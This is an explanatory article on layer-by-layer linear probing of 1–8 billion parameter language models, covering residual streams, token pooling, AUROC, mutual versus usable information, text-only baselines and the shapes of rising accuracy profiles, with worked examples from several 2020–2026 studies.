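# Layer-by-layer decodability of internal features in language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters

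## How a feature is read from each layer of a language model

To measure layer-by-layer decodability, researchers pick a property of a text, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, and test how well a very simple classifier can recover it from the numbers a language model holds partway through its computation. They repeat the test at every layer, or stage of the computation, and plot the scores as a curve called a layer profile. In models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the curve sometimes climbs steadily from the first layer to the last. It can also be flat, have several humps, or jump irregularly from layer to layer.

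### From text to activation vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. This input embedding counts as layer 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, which are blocks of the same design. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

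A layer has two parts. Attention mixes information across token positions, and in these models it works backwards only: a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

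$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the sum of the first two terms. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Applying the formula repeatedly shows that $h_\ell$ is the input embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP parts of layers 1 to $\ell$ have added. This running sum is called the residual stream because, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. A token's activation vector at layer $\ell$ is the value of this sum at the token's position.

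Information that an early layer adds may not stay readable to the end, because a later addition can cancel or swamp it. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine how a feature's readability changes from layer to layer.

### Features and probes

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that can be labelled, such as the tense of a verb, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether an answer is correct. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a structure in the activations that also changes the model's behaviour when manipulated. A layer profile involves no manipulation, so the looser sense fits here.

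A probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations while the model itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points, which take readings without disturbing the thing they measure. The usual probe for a yes-or-no feature is logistic regression:

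$$p(y=1 \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe learns only a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector by the corresponding weight, adds the products and $b$, and converts the total into a probability. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the sum of the products measures how far along that direction a text's activation vector lies.

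### One layer sweep, step by step

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a typical sweep in *Structured but Silent*. They tested whether a model's activations show, before it starts its reply, what kind of outside help a request needs. They split the question into three yes-or-no features: whether the request depends on information from an external source; whether it calls for some processing, such as arithmetic or comparison; and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does.

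The first step is to collect labelled texts. Choo and colleagues assembled 1,600 requests for training, 160 for validation and 920 for testing, and balanced the training and test sets across the eight possible combinations of labels. Part of the data came from existing benchmarks, and language models generated much of the rest. The generated requests came in families of eight that shared a scenario, and they kept each family within one of the three sets so that a probe could not score well on a test request by having trained on a near copy.

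Next, the researchers run each request through the frozen model once and store one vector per layer. Each layer produces a vector for every token, so they have to choose which one to keep or how to combine them, a step called token pooling. Choo and colleagues keep the vector of the prompt's last token, which can attend to the whole request. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, instead average the vectors of all tokens except special markers and padding. For features of single words, Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use the vector of the word itself, or of its last piece if the model has split it.

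The choice of pooling can by itself change how a probe's accuracy varies across layers. Chat models wrap every request in a fixed template, so the last token of the prompt is often the same for all texts. When it is, its vector at layer 0 is also the same for all texts, so accuracy starts at chance and rises as attention brings in information from the request. An average over tokens already reflects which words occur in the text at layer 0, so accuracy may start high for a feature that can be recognized from vocabulary.

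Then comes the fitting. Choo and colleagues rescale each entry of the vectors to mean zero and unit variance, with statistics from the training texts only, and fit a separate probe for every layer and every feature. For Llama 3.1 8B that makes 96 probes. Each one minimises

$$\sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the rescaled vector of text $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, written as $+1$ or $-1$. The first term penalises wrong and hesitant answers. The second, the regularisation term, penalises large weights. It matters because the probe has 4,096 weights and only 1,600 texts to learn from. With more weights than texts, a linear probe can nearly always reproduce its training labels perfectly, even labels that someone has assigned by tossing a coin. Training accuracy is therefore worthless here, and only scores on unseen texts say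 anything.

The last step is to score the probes on those unseen texts and plot the scores against depth. Choo and colleagues use the validation set to choose the best layer for each feature, its peak layer, and report accuracy on the test set. In the same model and on the same texts, the external-source feature peaks at layer 14 with 97.28 per cent accuracy, the processing feature at layer 7 with the same accuracy, and the world-changing feature at layer 16 with 99.24 per cent. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because, with 160 validation texts, a single text changes the accuracy by 0.6 of a percentage point, and neighbouring layers may differ by no more than that.

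Other studies use mostly the same method to read different features. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer and probes the last token for correctness. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), Wang, Qiu and colleagues damage copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then train probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

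### The two axes of a profile

The vertical axis usually shows accuracy, the share of unseen texts that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the score of a classifier that ignores its input. With two equally common labels, chance is 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of the texts carry the same label, always giving that label scores 90 per cent. Choo and colleagues also measure how often all three features are right at once, which lowers chance to 12.5 per cent. Their probes on Llama 3.1 8B reach 94.02 per cent on this measure, but a classifier that saw only the words and word pairs of the request reached 83.26 per cent, so scoring well above chance does not require a language model.

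Accuracy also depends on a threshold, normally a probability of 0.5, above which the probe answers yes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the threshold. It is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Wang and colleagues prefer it where a benchmark has unequal numbers of the two labels, and they compute it by comparing every positive text $s$ with every negative text $s'$:

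$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{s}\sum_{s'} \left( \mathbb{1}[f(s) > f(s')] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[f(s) = f(s')] \right)$$

Here $f$ is the probe's score, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Ties count as one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

Suppose a probe scores two positive texts at 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative texts at 0.6 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, it classifies two of the four texts correctly, which is chance level. But the positive text has the higher score in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The same probes can therefore have different layer-by-layer profiles in accuracy and AUROC.

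The horizontal axis shows either the layer number or the relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 14 of 32 has a relative depth of 43.8 per cent. Layer numbering differs slightly between papers. Odonnat and colleagues number the blocks from zero, so their "layer 18" in a 32-layer model is the nineteenth block, which is layer 19 when 0 stands for the embedding. An offset of one does not affect the broad shape of a curve, but it matters when two papers seem to disagree about the location of a peak.

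### The models

The table lists the models that researchers most often study in this size range. The layer count for Qwen2.5 3B comes from *What are They Thinking?* (2026), and the count for Mistral 7B comes from *BACH-V* (2026). The other layer counts come from Odonnat and colleagues and from Li and Subramani.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 1.24 | 16 |
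| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | 3.21 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 8.03 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Alibaba | 1.54 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Alibaba | 3 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | 7.62 | 28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Alibaba | 1.72 | 28 |
| Qwen3 4B | Alibaba | 4.02 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 8.19 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | 2.61 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 1 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 7 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | EleutherAI | 6.9 | 32 |
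| OLMo 2 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 7.3 | 32 |

The number of layers in a model does not depend only on its parameter count. Qwen2.5 3B has eight more layers than Qwen2.5 7B, and Gemma 3 1B has ten more than Llama 3.2 1B. Comparisons between models therefore use relative depth. Many of these models also come in two versions, a base version trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned version trained to follow requests. Wang and colleagues probe base models and Choo and colleagues probe instruction-tuned ones, so two papers that name the same model may have studied different versions of it.

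Models in this size range are popular for probing mostly because researchers can access their activations. Companies that offer a model only through a chat window or a programming interface do not provide these. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3 models with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but they could probe only the Llama models and used prompts to test the other two. They chose Llama 3 partly because it comes in several sizes with a shared architecture.

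The other reason is that this takes little memory and storage. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Storing one vector for each of its 32 layers takes about a quarter of a megabyte per text, or roughly 0.7 gigabytes for all 2,680 requests of Choo and colleagues and about 26 gigabytes for the 100,000 or so sentences of Wang and colleagues. Keeping every token's vector would multiply this storage by the average number of tokens per text.

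### Two shapes and a question

Here are two invented profiles for a 32-layer model and a feature with a chance level of 50 per cent. The entries are accuracies in per cent.

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 55 | 61 | 68 | 74 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Profile B | 71 | 83 | 74 | 86 | 77 | 85 | 73 | 80 |

Profile A rises all the way to the last layer. Profile B is well above chance from the start and goes up and down with no obvious trend, with its highest value at layer 16. A natural interpretation of A is that the model works the feature out gradually, with each layer contributing a little. In B, the model may compute the feature early and then repeatedly disturb and restore it, or several groups of layers may handle it separately. The peaks in B may also come from the choice of test texts rather than from the model, and would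 then appear at different layers with a second set of texts. We can't tell from the table which of these explanations is right.

Real profiles raise the same difficulty, even when they are regular. McGovern and colleagues used probes to rank candidate passages by rhetorical or narrative similarity. Rhetorical similarity meant that two stretches of a sermon by Augustine mirror each other in form, and narrative similarity meant that two stories illustrate the same proverb. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every true match ranks above every false one. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the rhetorical score rose from about 0.73 in the earliest layers to between 0.93 and 0.94 around layers 8 and 9, and it stayed above 0.90 through the last layer. The narrative score was between 0.33 and 0.35 at every layer.

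The gradual rise in the rhetorical curve may have more to do with where a passage stands than with how it is written. Parallel passages in a sermon tend to stand close together, and when McGovern and colleagues ranked the candidates by distance in the text, without using activations, the ranking scored 0.98, higher than any layer.

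## What it means for a feature to be decodable at a layer

A ranking by distance alone beat every layer of Llama at matching Augustine's parallel passages, so a high score at a layer can mean less than it seems to. Suppose that a linear probe detects negation with 95 per cent accuracy from the vectors at layer 12 of some model. That score supports three claims to very different degrees: that information about negation is present at layer 12, that a linear probe can access it there, and that the model uses it when it writes its answer. Whether the model uses the information is a causal question, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Presence and accessibility are closer to what a probe measures, but they also differ, and people confuse them most easily when the score rises from layer to layer.

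### The argument from rising accuracy

A rising profile invites the following argument:

1. A probe can predict a feature of unseen texts better than chance only if its input contains information about the feature.
2. The probe for layer 20 predicts the feature better than the probe for layer 10.
3. So layer 20 contains more information about the feature than layer 10.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. It is false if "information" has its standard technical meaning and "layer" means all the vectors at that depth.

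The technical meaning is mutual information. Write $T$ for the feature's label and $h_\ell$ for all the token vectors at layer $\ell$. The mutual information between them is

$$I(T;h_\ell) = H(T) - H(T \mid h_\ell)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the vectors, and $H(T \mid h_\ell)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who has seen them. Both are in bits. A yes-or-no feature with equally common labels has $H(T) = 1$. If the vectors settle the label, the mutual information is one bit, and if they are irrelevant to it, it is zero.

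The data processing inequality is a theorem about this quantity. Suppose that some procedure computes $Z$ from $Y$ and has no other access to $T$. Then

$$I(T;Z) \le I(T;Y)$$

Anyone who has $Y$ can run the procedure to obtain $Z$, so they can infer from $Y$ anything they could infer from $Z$.

A frozen language model is a procedure of this kind. It computes the vectors of layer 11 from those of layer 10, without a second look at the text, and it computes layer 12 from layer 11 in the same way. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, relies on the same fact: every later layer is a fixed function of any earlier one. The inequality therefore holds at each step:

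$$I(T;h_0) \ge I(T;h_1) \ge \dots \ge I(T;h_L)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. Layer 20 can't contain more information about the feature than layer 10, whatever the two probes score.

To see where the argument goes wrong, it helps to split a probe's error into two parts. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use a standard identity for this:

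$$\text{loss of the probe} = H(T \mid h_\ell) + \text{estimation error}$$

The loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The estimation error, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from those of the ideal reader. Suppose the loss is 0.6 bits at layer 10 and 0.2 bits at layer 20. The uncertainty may be zero at both layers, in which case both losses are entirely estimation error, so the drop doesn't establish that the vectors at layer 20 leave less uncertainty, as the argument assumes. If the probe reads all the vectors of the layer, the inequality guarantees that any improvement with depth comes from a smaller estimation error.

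### What one token's vector contains

Most probes read a single token's vector, or an average, rather than all the vectors, and for these the inequality gives no such guarantee. The model computes a token's vector at layer 11 from the layer-10 vectors of that token and the tokens before it, so the vector can gain information it lacked at layer 10. *InfoFlow* (2026), a theoretical framework, tracks this by assigning each vector the set of input positions it draws on. At layer 0 the set contains only the token's own position, and attention adds others. In "the food was not wonderful", the word "not" can affect the vector for "wonderful" from layer 1 onward, but not at layer 0.

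*How Much is Left?* (2026) uses probes on the current token's vector in Qwen3 4B to predict how many tokens remain in the model's answer to a school mathematics problem. The average error is high in the early layers, drops mostly in the middle third and levels off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The layer-0 probe does far worse than a probe that uses all layers together, so the current token alone is not enough to predict the remaining length well. Information from earlier positions has to reach the vector first.

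For single tokens, the argument from rising accuracy is sound for the step from layer 0 to layer 1, but probably not much further. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for almost all parameter settings, different prompts give different final vectors at the last token. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that coincided in any model or at any layer they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. If every prompt has its own vector, that vector determines the prompt and every label that depends only on the prompt, so a big enough lookup table could recover the label from layer 1.

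Nobody could build that table, and a classifier trained on a few thousand texts can make little use of a distance of 0.001 between vectors of 4,096 entries. These limits make the information hard to read, but it is still present. Likewise, if a probe succeeds at layer 15 and fails at layer 30, the model has not necessarily discarded the feature in between. Nikolaou and colleagues themselves conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails.

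An average over tokens can gain information with depth. The model computes layer 11 from the separate token vectors at layer 10, so the average at layer 11 isn't a function of the average at layer 10.

### The dispute over what probing measures

If mutual information never rises from layer to layer and hardly ever falls, it is hard to see the purpose of a layer profile. Pimentel and colleagues argued that probing should aim to estimate mutual information. Despite the common preference for simple probes, they recommended using the most accurate probe researchers can train, however complex, because it leaves the smallest estimation error. But they also proved that if a model gives different sentences different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about any feature as the sentences do. A perfect probe for parts of speech would therefore measure how far an English sentence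 determines the parts of speech of its words, which is a fact about English and would be the same for any such model. They wrote that, on this understanding of probing, looking for syntax in a model's vectors is "nonsensical".

Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They probed a multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google, for parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's vectors determine the word, so they can't contain less information about its part of speech than the word alone. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was lower than the one for fastText, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. They also called on the field to define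 "ease of extraction" rigorously, but did not attempt it themselves.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accepted the inequality but rejected the conclusion because, in their view, "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". An encrypted document and its plain version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information ignores the computation needed to break the encryption. Real readers have limited computation, so the plain version is more useful to them. A model's layers may similarly make information easier to use. Alain and Bengio had made a similar point about images: the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion contain at least as much information as the displayed picture, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

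Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) then revised Pimentel's earlier position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They observe that the earlier analysis covered only the limit of unlimited data, where nobody would need a pre-trained model. They replace mutual information with the amount of information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples, which can increase when the data is processed. Both sides thus came to measure ease of extraction, but they still restrict the probe differently. Hewitt and colleagues fix the kind of function it may compute, while Pimentel and Cotterell limit how many examples it learns from.

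### Information that a given probe can use

The definition that Hewitt and colleagues build on comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It starts from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for instance all logistic regression probes. Each predictor $f$ takes a vector $x$ and returns a probability for each label. The uncertainty that remains for a reader restricted to this family is the lowest average loss that any member can reach:

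$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](t)\right]$$

Here $\inf$ picks out the lowest value that the members of the family can approach, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts with vector $x$ and label $t$. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues call $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty that the vector brings:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid X)$$

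Here $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no input and can only learn how common each label is. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For any smaller family, the data processing inequality can fail. For example, let $X$ be an encrypted text, $t(X)$ its decryption and $\mathcal{V}$ a family of ordinary text classifiers. Then $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to T)$ is close to zero but $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to T)$ is not, even though $t(X)$ is a function of $X$.

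If the accuracy of linear probes rises from layer to layer, that is evidence that later layers contain more information that linear probes can use. This conclusion is specific to linear probes, because accuracy may change differently across layers for another type of probe, such as a small neural network trained on the same vectors.

Usable information about a feature can rise across layers even when the model has not learned the feature, so the rise alone does not establish its cause. Random transformations can also make categories easier to separate. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training, while its parameters were still random, and the error of their linear probes fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the layers.

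### Sentiment and negation in Gemma 3 1B

Two experiments in Leung (2026), *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, show the difference between a feature's presence and its accessibility. Leung trained linear probes on vectors from Gemma 3 1B, averaged over all tokens. The prompts put positive or negative adjectives into fixed templates. Leung used different sentiment words for training and testing so that memorising words would not help the probe.

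For plain sentiment, with 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts, the probe labelled every test prompt correctly at layer 0, where the model has only looked up the token embeddings. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 through most of the 26 layers and dipped to between 0.96 and 0.98 in the deepest ones. The test prompts used different vocabulary from the training prompts, but the probe could still rely on word embeddings. "Glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned to classify one will also classify the other correctly.

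Leung then changed the label so that no single word could give it away. The new label is the sentiment of the whole phrase after any negation. It is the exclusive-or of two simpler features, that is, it equals 1 when exactly one of them does:

| Phrase | Positive adjective ($P$) | Negation ($N$) | Positive overall ($P \oplus N$) | Both ($P \times N$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
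| not wonderful | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| terrible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not terrible | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No linear probe can classify all four rows correctly from $P$ and $N$. Such a probe computes a score $w_P P + w_N N + b$ and outputs "positive" when the score is above zero. Classifying "wonderful" and "not terrible" correctly requires $w_P + b > 0$ and $w_N + b > 0$, which add up to $w_P + w_N + 2b > 0$. Classifying "terrible" and "not wonderful" correctly requires $b < 0$ and $w_P + w_N + b < 0$, which add up to $w_P + w_N + 2b < 0$, contradicting the first sum.

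A well-placed threshold could still get three of the four rows right, but logistic regression doesn't find it because it minimises the loss, not the number of mistakes. When the four cases are equally common, any weights that lower the loss on some rows raise it at least as much on the others. The loss is lowest when all the weights are zero and the probe always outputs 0.5. That loss is one bit per phrase, the same as without $P$ and $N$, so the linearly usable information in them is exactly zero, even though their mutual information with the label is one bit because together they determine it.

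Suppose that some layer adds the last column of the table, $P \times N$, to the vector as a third entry. The label equals $P + N - 2(P \times N)$, which is linear in the three entries, so a probe can now classify every row correctly and push the loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its weights. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information does not change. A transformer can compute the third entry. Attention can copy the negation to the position of the adjective, and a unit in the MLP can then output $\max(0, P + N - 1)$, which is 1 for "not wonderful" and 0 for the other three phrases.

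In Gemma, with 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts, the accuracy for the combined label developed as follows:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

Probe accuracy stayed at the ceiling in later layers. Probes that Leung trained on shuffled labels remained near chance at every layer, so the rise in accuracy doesn't come from the probes fitting noise. The drop at layer 3 amounts to about five of the 64 test prompts and may be due to chance.

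The input at layer 0 already contains the information needed to determine the combined sentiment, since anyone who reads "not terrible" can work it out, so Leung's description of the sentiment as absent there is strictly wrong. But the average embedding doesn't hold it in a form that a linear probe can use, and the first eight layers convert it into one. Leung points out that the experiment doesn't identify which attention heads or MLP units do this. Because the experiment used short phrases in fixed templates, it also doesn't show at which layer the same thing would happen in ordinary prose. It does show that the scores at earlier layers are needed to tell whether a feature that scores 1.000 at layer 8 was linearly decodable from the start or became so later.

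### Baselines at layer 0 and from the text alone

Every profile should include layer 0. If the probe does as well there as at any other layer, the later scores are no evidence that the model's layers computed the feature.

How much the layer-0 score can reveal depends on the pooling, though. With averaged vectors, a linear probe at layer 0 computes

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot e_i) + b$$

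where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Each token contributes a fixed amount, $w \cdot e_i$, whatever stands next to it. This makes the probe a bag-of-words classifier, one that takes account of which words occur and ignores their arrangement. Leung also ran such a classifier directly on the tokens, and it too scored at chance on the combined label. With last-token vectors and a fixed chat template, the layer-0 score is at chance even for a feature that a single word gives away, so it is no check on the later layers. Researchers then need a separate classifier that sees only the text.

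Subtracting the layer-0 score from the later ones can also mislead. A deep layer may have lost some of what the embedding offered and gained something new, and the difference between the scores would hide the gain. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the layer-0 vector $B$ together with the later vector $h_\ell$, train another on $B$ with zeros in place of $h_\ell$, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h_\ell]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

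$\mathrm{Perf}$ is the probe's performance on unseen data. A test on RoBERTa, a 12-layer model from 2019, compared the method above with simple subtraction. With subtraction, information about parts of speech seemed to decay in the later layers. With the other method, the part of that information that the embedding could not supply persisted much deeper, and only the part that the word itself reveals faded. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same pattern. So the choice of baseline can change the shape of a profile as well as its height, at least for features that depend heavily on the word.

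A text-only baseline, by contrast, gives one number for the whole model and appears on the plot as a horizontal line. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls it the floor and pairs it with a ceiling, the best score that the full text allows. By the data processing inequality no layer can beat the ceiling. The informative quantity is then the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

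Garg applied this to well-known probing results from 2022 to 2024, most on Llama 2 models. One study had predicted users' age, gender, education and economic status from a model's activations with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. A classifier that counted short runs of text in the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, so the text alone can account for nearly all of the probes' accuracy. Another study had probed for whether statements are true. On statements that compare two numbers, the text classifier reached 0.97 to 0.99. But when Garg trained it on those comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it fell to 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97 in the same test. With the ceiling at 1, that gives $U = 0.94$, so this result is much stronger evidence about the activations than the first study's, despite similar probe accuracy.

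*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a text-only classifier across the layers of several current small models. The models read a story in which something goes wrong, reasoned in writing, and then judged how far a character was responsible or to blame. The probes decoded five features of the story from the vector the model uses to predict its verdict, including whether the character acted intentionally and whether the character had a duty to prevent the harm. Intention and duty were the easiest to decode, at close to 90 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen3 models, against a chance level of 50 per cent. The text-only classifier was similar to a bag of words, but it counted sequences of three to five text characters and gave more weight to the rarer ones. The probes beat it at most layers in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B,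 but not consistently in the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B.

For the three larger models, this is decent evidence that a linear probe can get more from the activations than surface wording provides. The test was stricter than most, since for the invented stories Yu and colleagues held out a whole type of scenario at a time, such as traffic accidents, so that neither classifier could rely on a familiar setting. However, the comparison favours the probes in two ways. First, they read a vector that comes after the model's written reasoning, which the text classifier was not given. Second, the text classifier received the story without the question, so in the many stories with several characters it had the same input for each character, even where the correct labels differed. In one story, for example, a general, a platoon leader and a soldier all take part in a strike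 that injures workers, and only the general is unaware that anyone is in the building. A text classifier that also received the question would be a stronger baseline.

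## Profiles that rise with depth, and where the rise stops

The best-known rising profile comes from ResNet-50, an image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed. Each of its blocks adds to its input, much like the layers of a language model. ResNet-50 sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and the probes predicted those classes from each block's output. The table gives each probe's error rate on unseen photographs and the number of channels, or separate feature maps, that each block produces.

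| Position | Channels | Probe error, in order of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls at every block except the eighth, where it rises from 0.76 to 0.77. Alain and Bengio call this "almost perfectly monotonic" next to the table, but drop the qualifier in their abstract and conclusion. The difference matters little here, but it matters a good deal in later papers that use similar words for profiles that level off halfway or fall at the end.

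### What "increases with depth" can mean

At least four different profile shapes are described as rising with depth. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the largest drop that sampling error could plausibly explain. The example scores are invented, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

| Shape | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly monotone | Every layer scores higher than the one before | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
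| Monotone within error | No layer scores more than $\varepsilon$ below the best earlier layer | 0.60, 0.75, 0.74, 0.90 |
| Rise then plateau | From well before the last layer, all scores stay within $\varepsilon$ of the peak | 0.60, 0.89, 0.90, 0.89 |
| Rise then fall | The last layer scores more than $\varepsilon$ below the peak | 0.60, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78 |

The second condition compares each layer with the best earlier layer rather than the one just before it, because otherwise ten successive drops of 0.01 would all pass and a profile that had lost 0.10 would still count as monotone. The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the size of the test set. A drop of one percentage point is indistinguishable from noise with 160 test texts but may be clear with 10,000, so the same model can have a monotone profile in a small study and a late fall in a large one.

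A rise followed by a plateau often satisfies the second condition too. It should have its own name because it supports a different conclusion, that layers past the start of the plateau don't make the feature any easier for this kind of probe to read.

### Why the image classifier's profile rises

Alain and Bengio's explanation comes down to three premises:

1. Training pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, because the model's own final step is a linear classifier.
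2. The probes predict those same classes.
3. Each layer refines the output of the previous one, so separability builds up step by step.

The first two premises guarantee only that a probe will do well at the last layer, where the model's own classifier already does well. They don't imply that a probe should do better at block 9 than at block 8. Alain and Bengio call any separability in the middle layers a by-product of training, and they leave the near-monotone pattern for later research to explain.

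The rise depends on the third premise, which can fail even when the other two hold. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and added a connection that let the signal bypass the first half. The network could now learn the task, but probes showed no useful signal in the bypassed layers.

The rise in the ResNet profile may also be partly due to the probes having more inputs in later blocks. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, so a probe received 256 numbers in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last, and more inputs make it easier to separate classes linearly. This can't be the main reason for the rise, since the error drops from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, which all have 1,024 channels. Language model profiles don't have this problem, because the residual stream has the same width at every layer.

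For language models, the second premise usually fails. Their final step is also linear, but it separates possible next tokens, so training does not directly push negation, text complexity or problem difficulty to be linearly separable at the last layer. The exception is a feature that coincides with the next token. If a prompt ends with "Is this statement true? Answer yes or no", truth coincides with the next token whenever the model answers correctly, but it doesn't if the prompt is just the statement. Alain and Bengio's explanation may therefore apply to a feature under one prompt but not another.

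### Layer sweeps of 2023 and 2024

An early sweep of LLaMA 2, Meta's model family of 2023, used the next-token prediction itself as the measuring instrument. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, trained no probes. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and, at each layer, picked the answer option with the highest log-probability. These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

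| Task | Layer 1 | Best before the last two layers | Layer 31 | Layer 32 | Chance (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 3.8 | 51.4 (layer 29) | 48.1 | 57.9 | 10 |
| Finding the correct solution to a maths problem | 44.8 | 52.1 (layer 26) | 42.2 | 47.0 | 20 |
| Logical reasoning | 14.4 | 21.4 (layer 26) | 20.2 | 20.0 | 25 |

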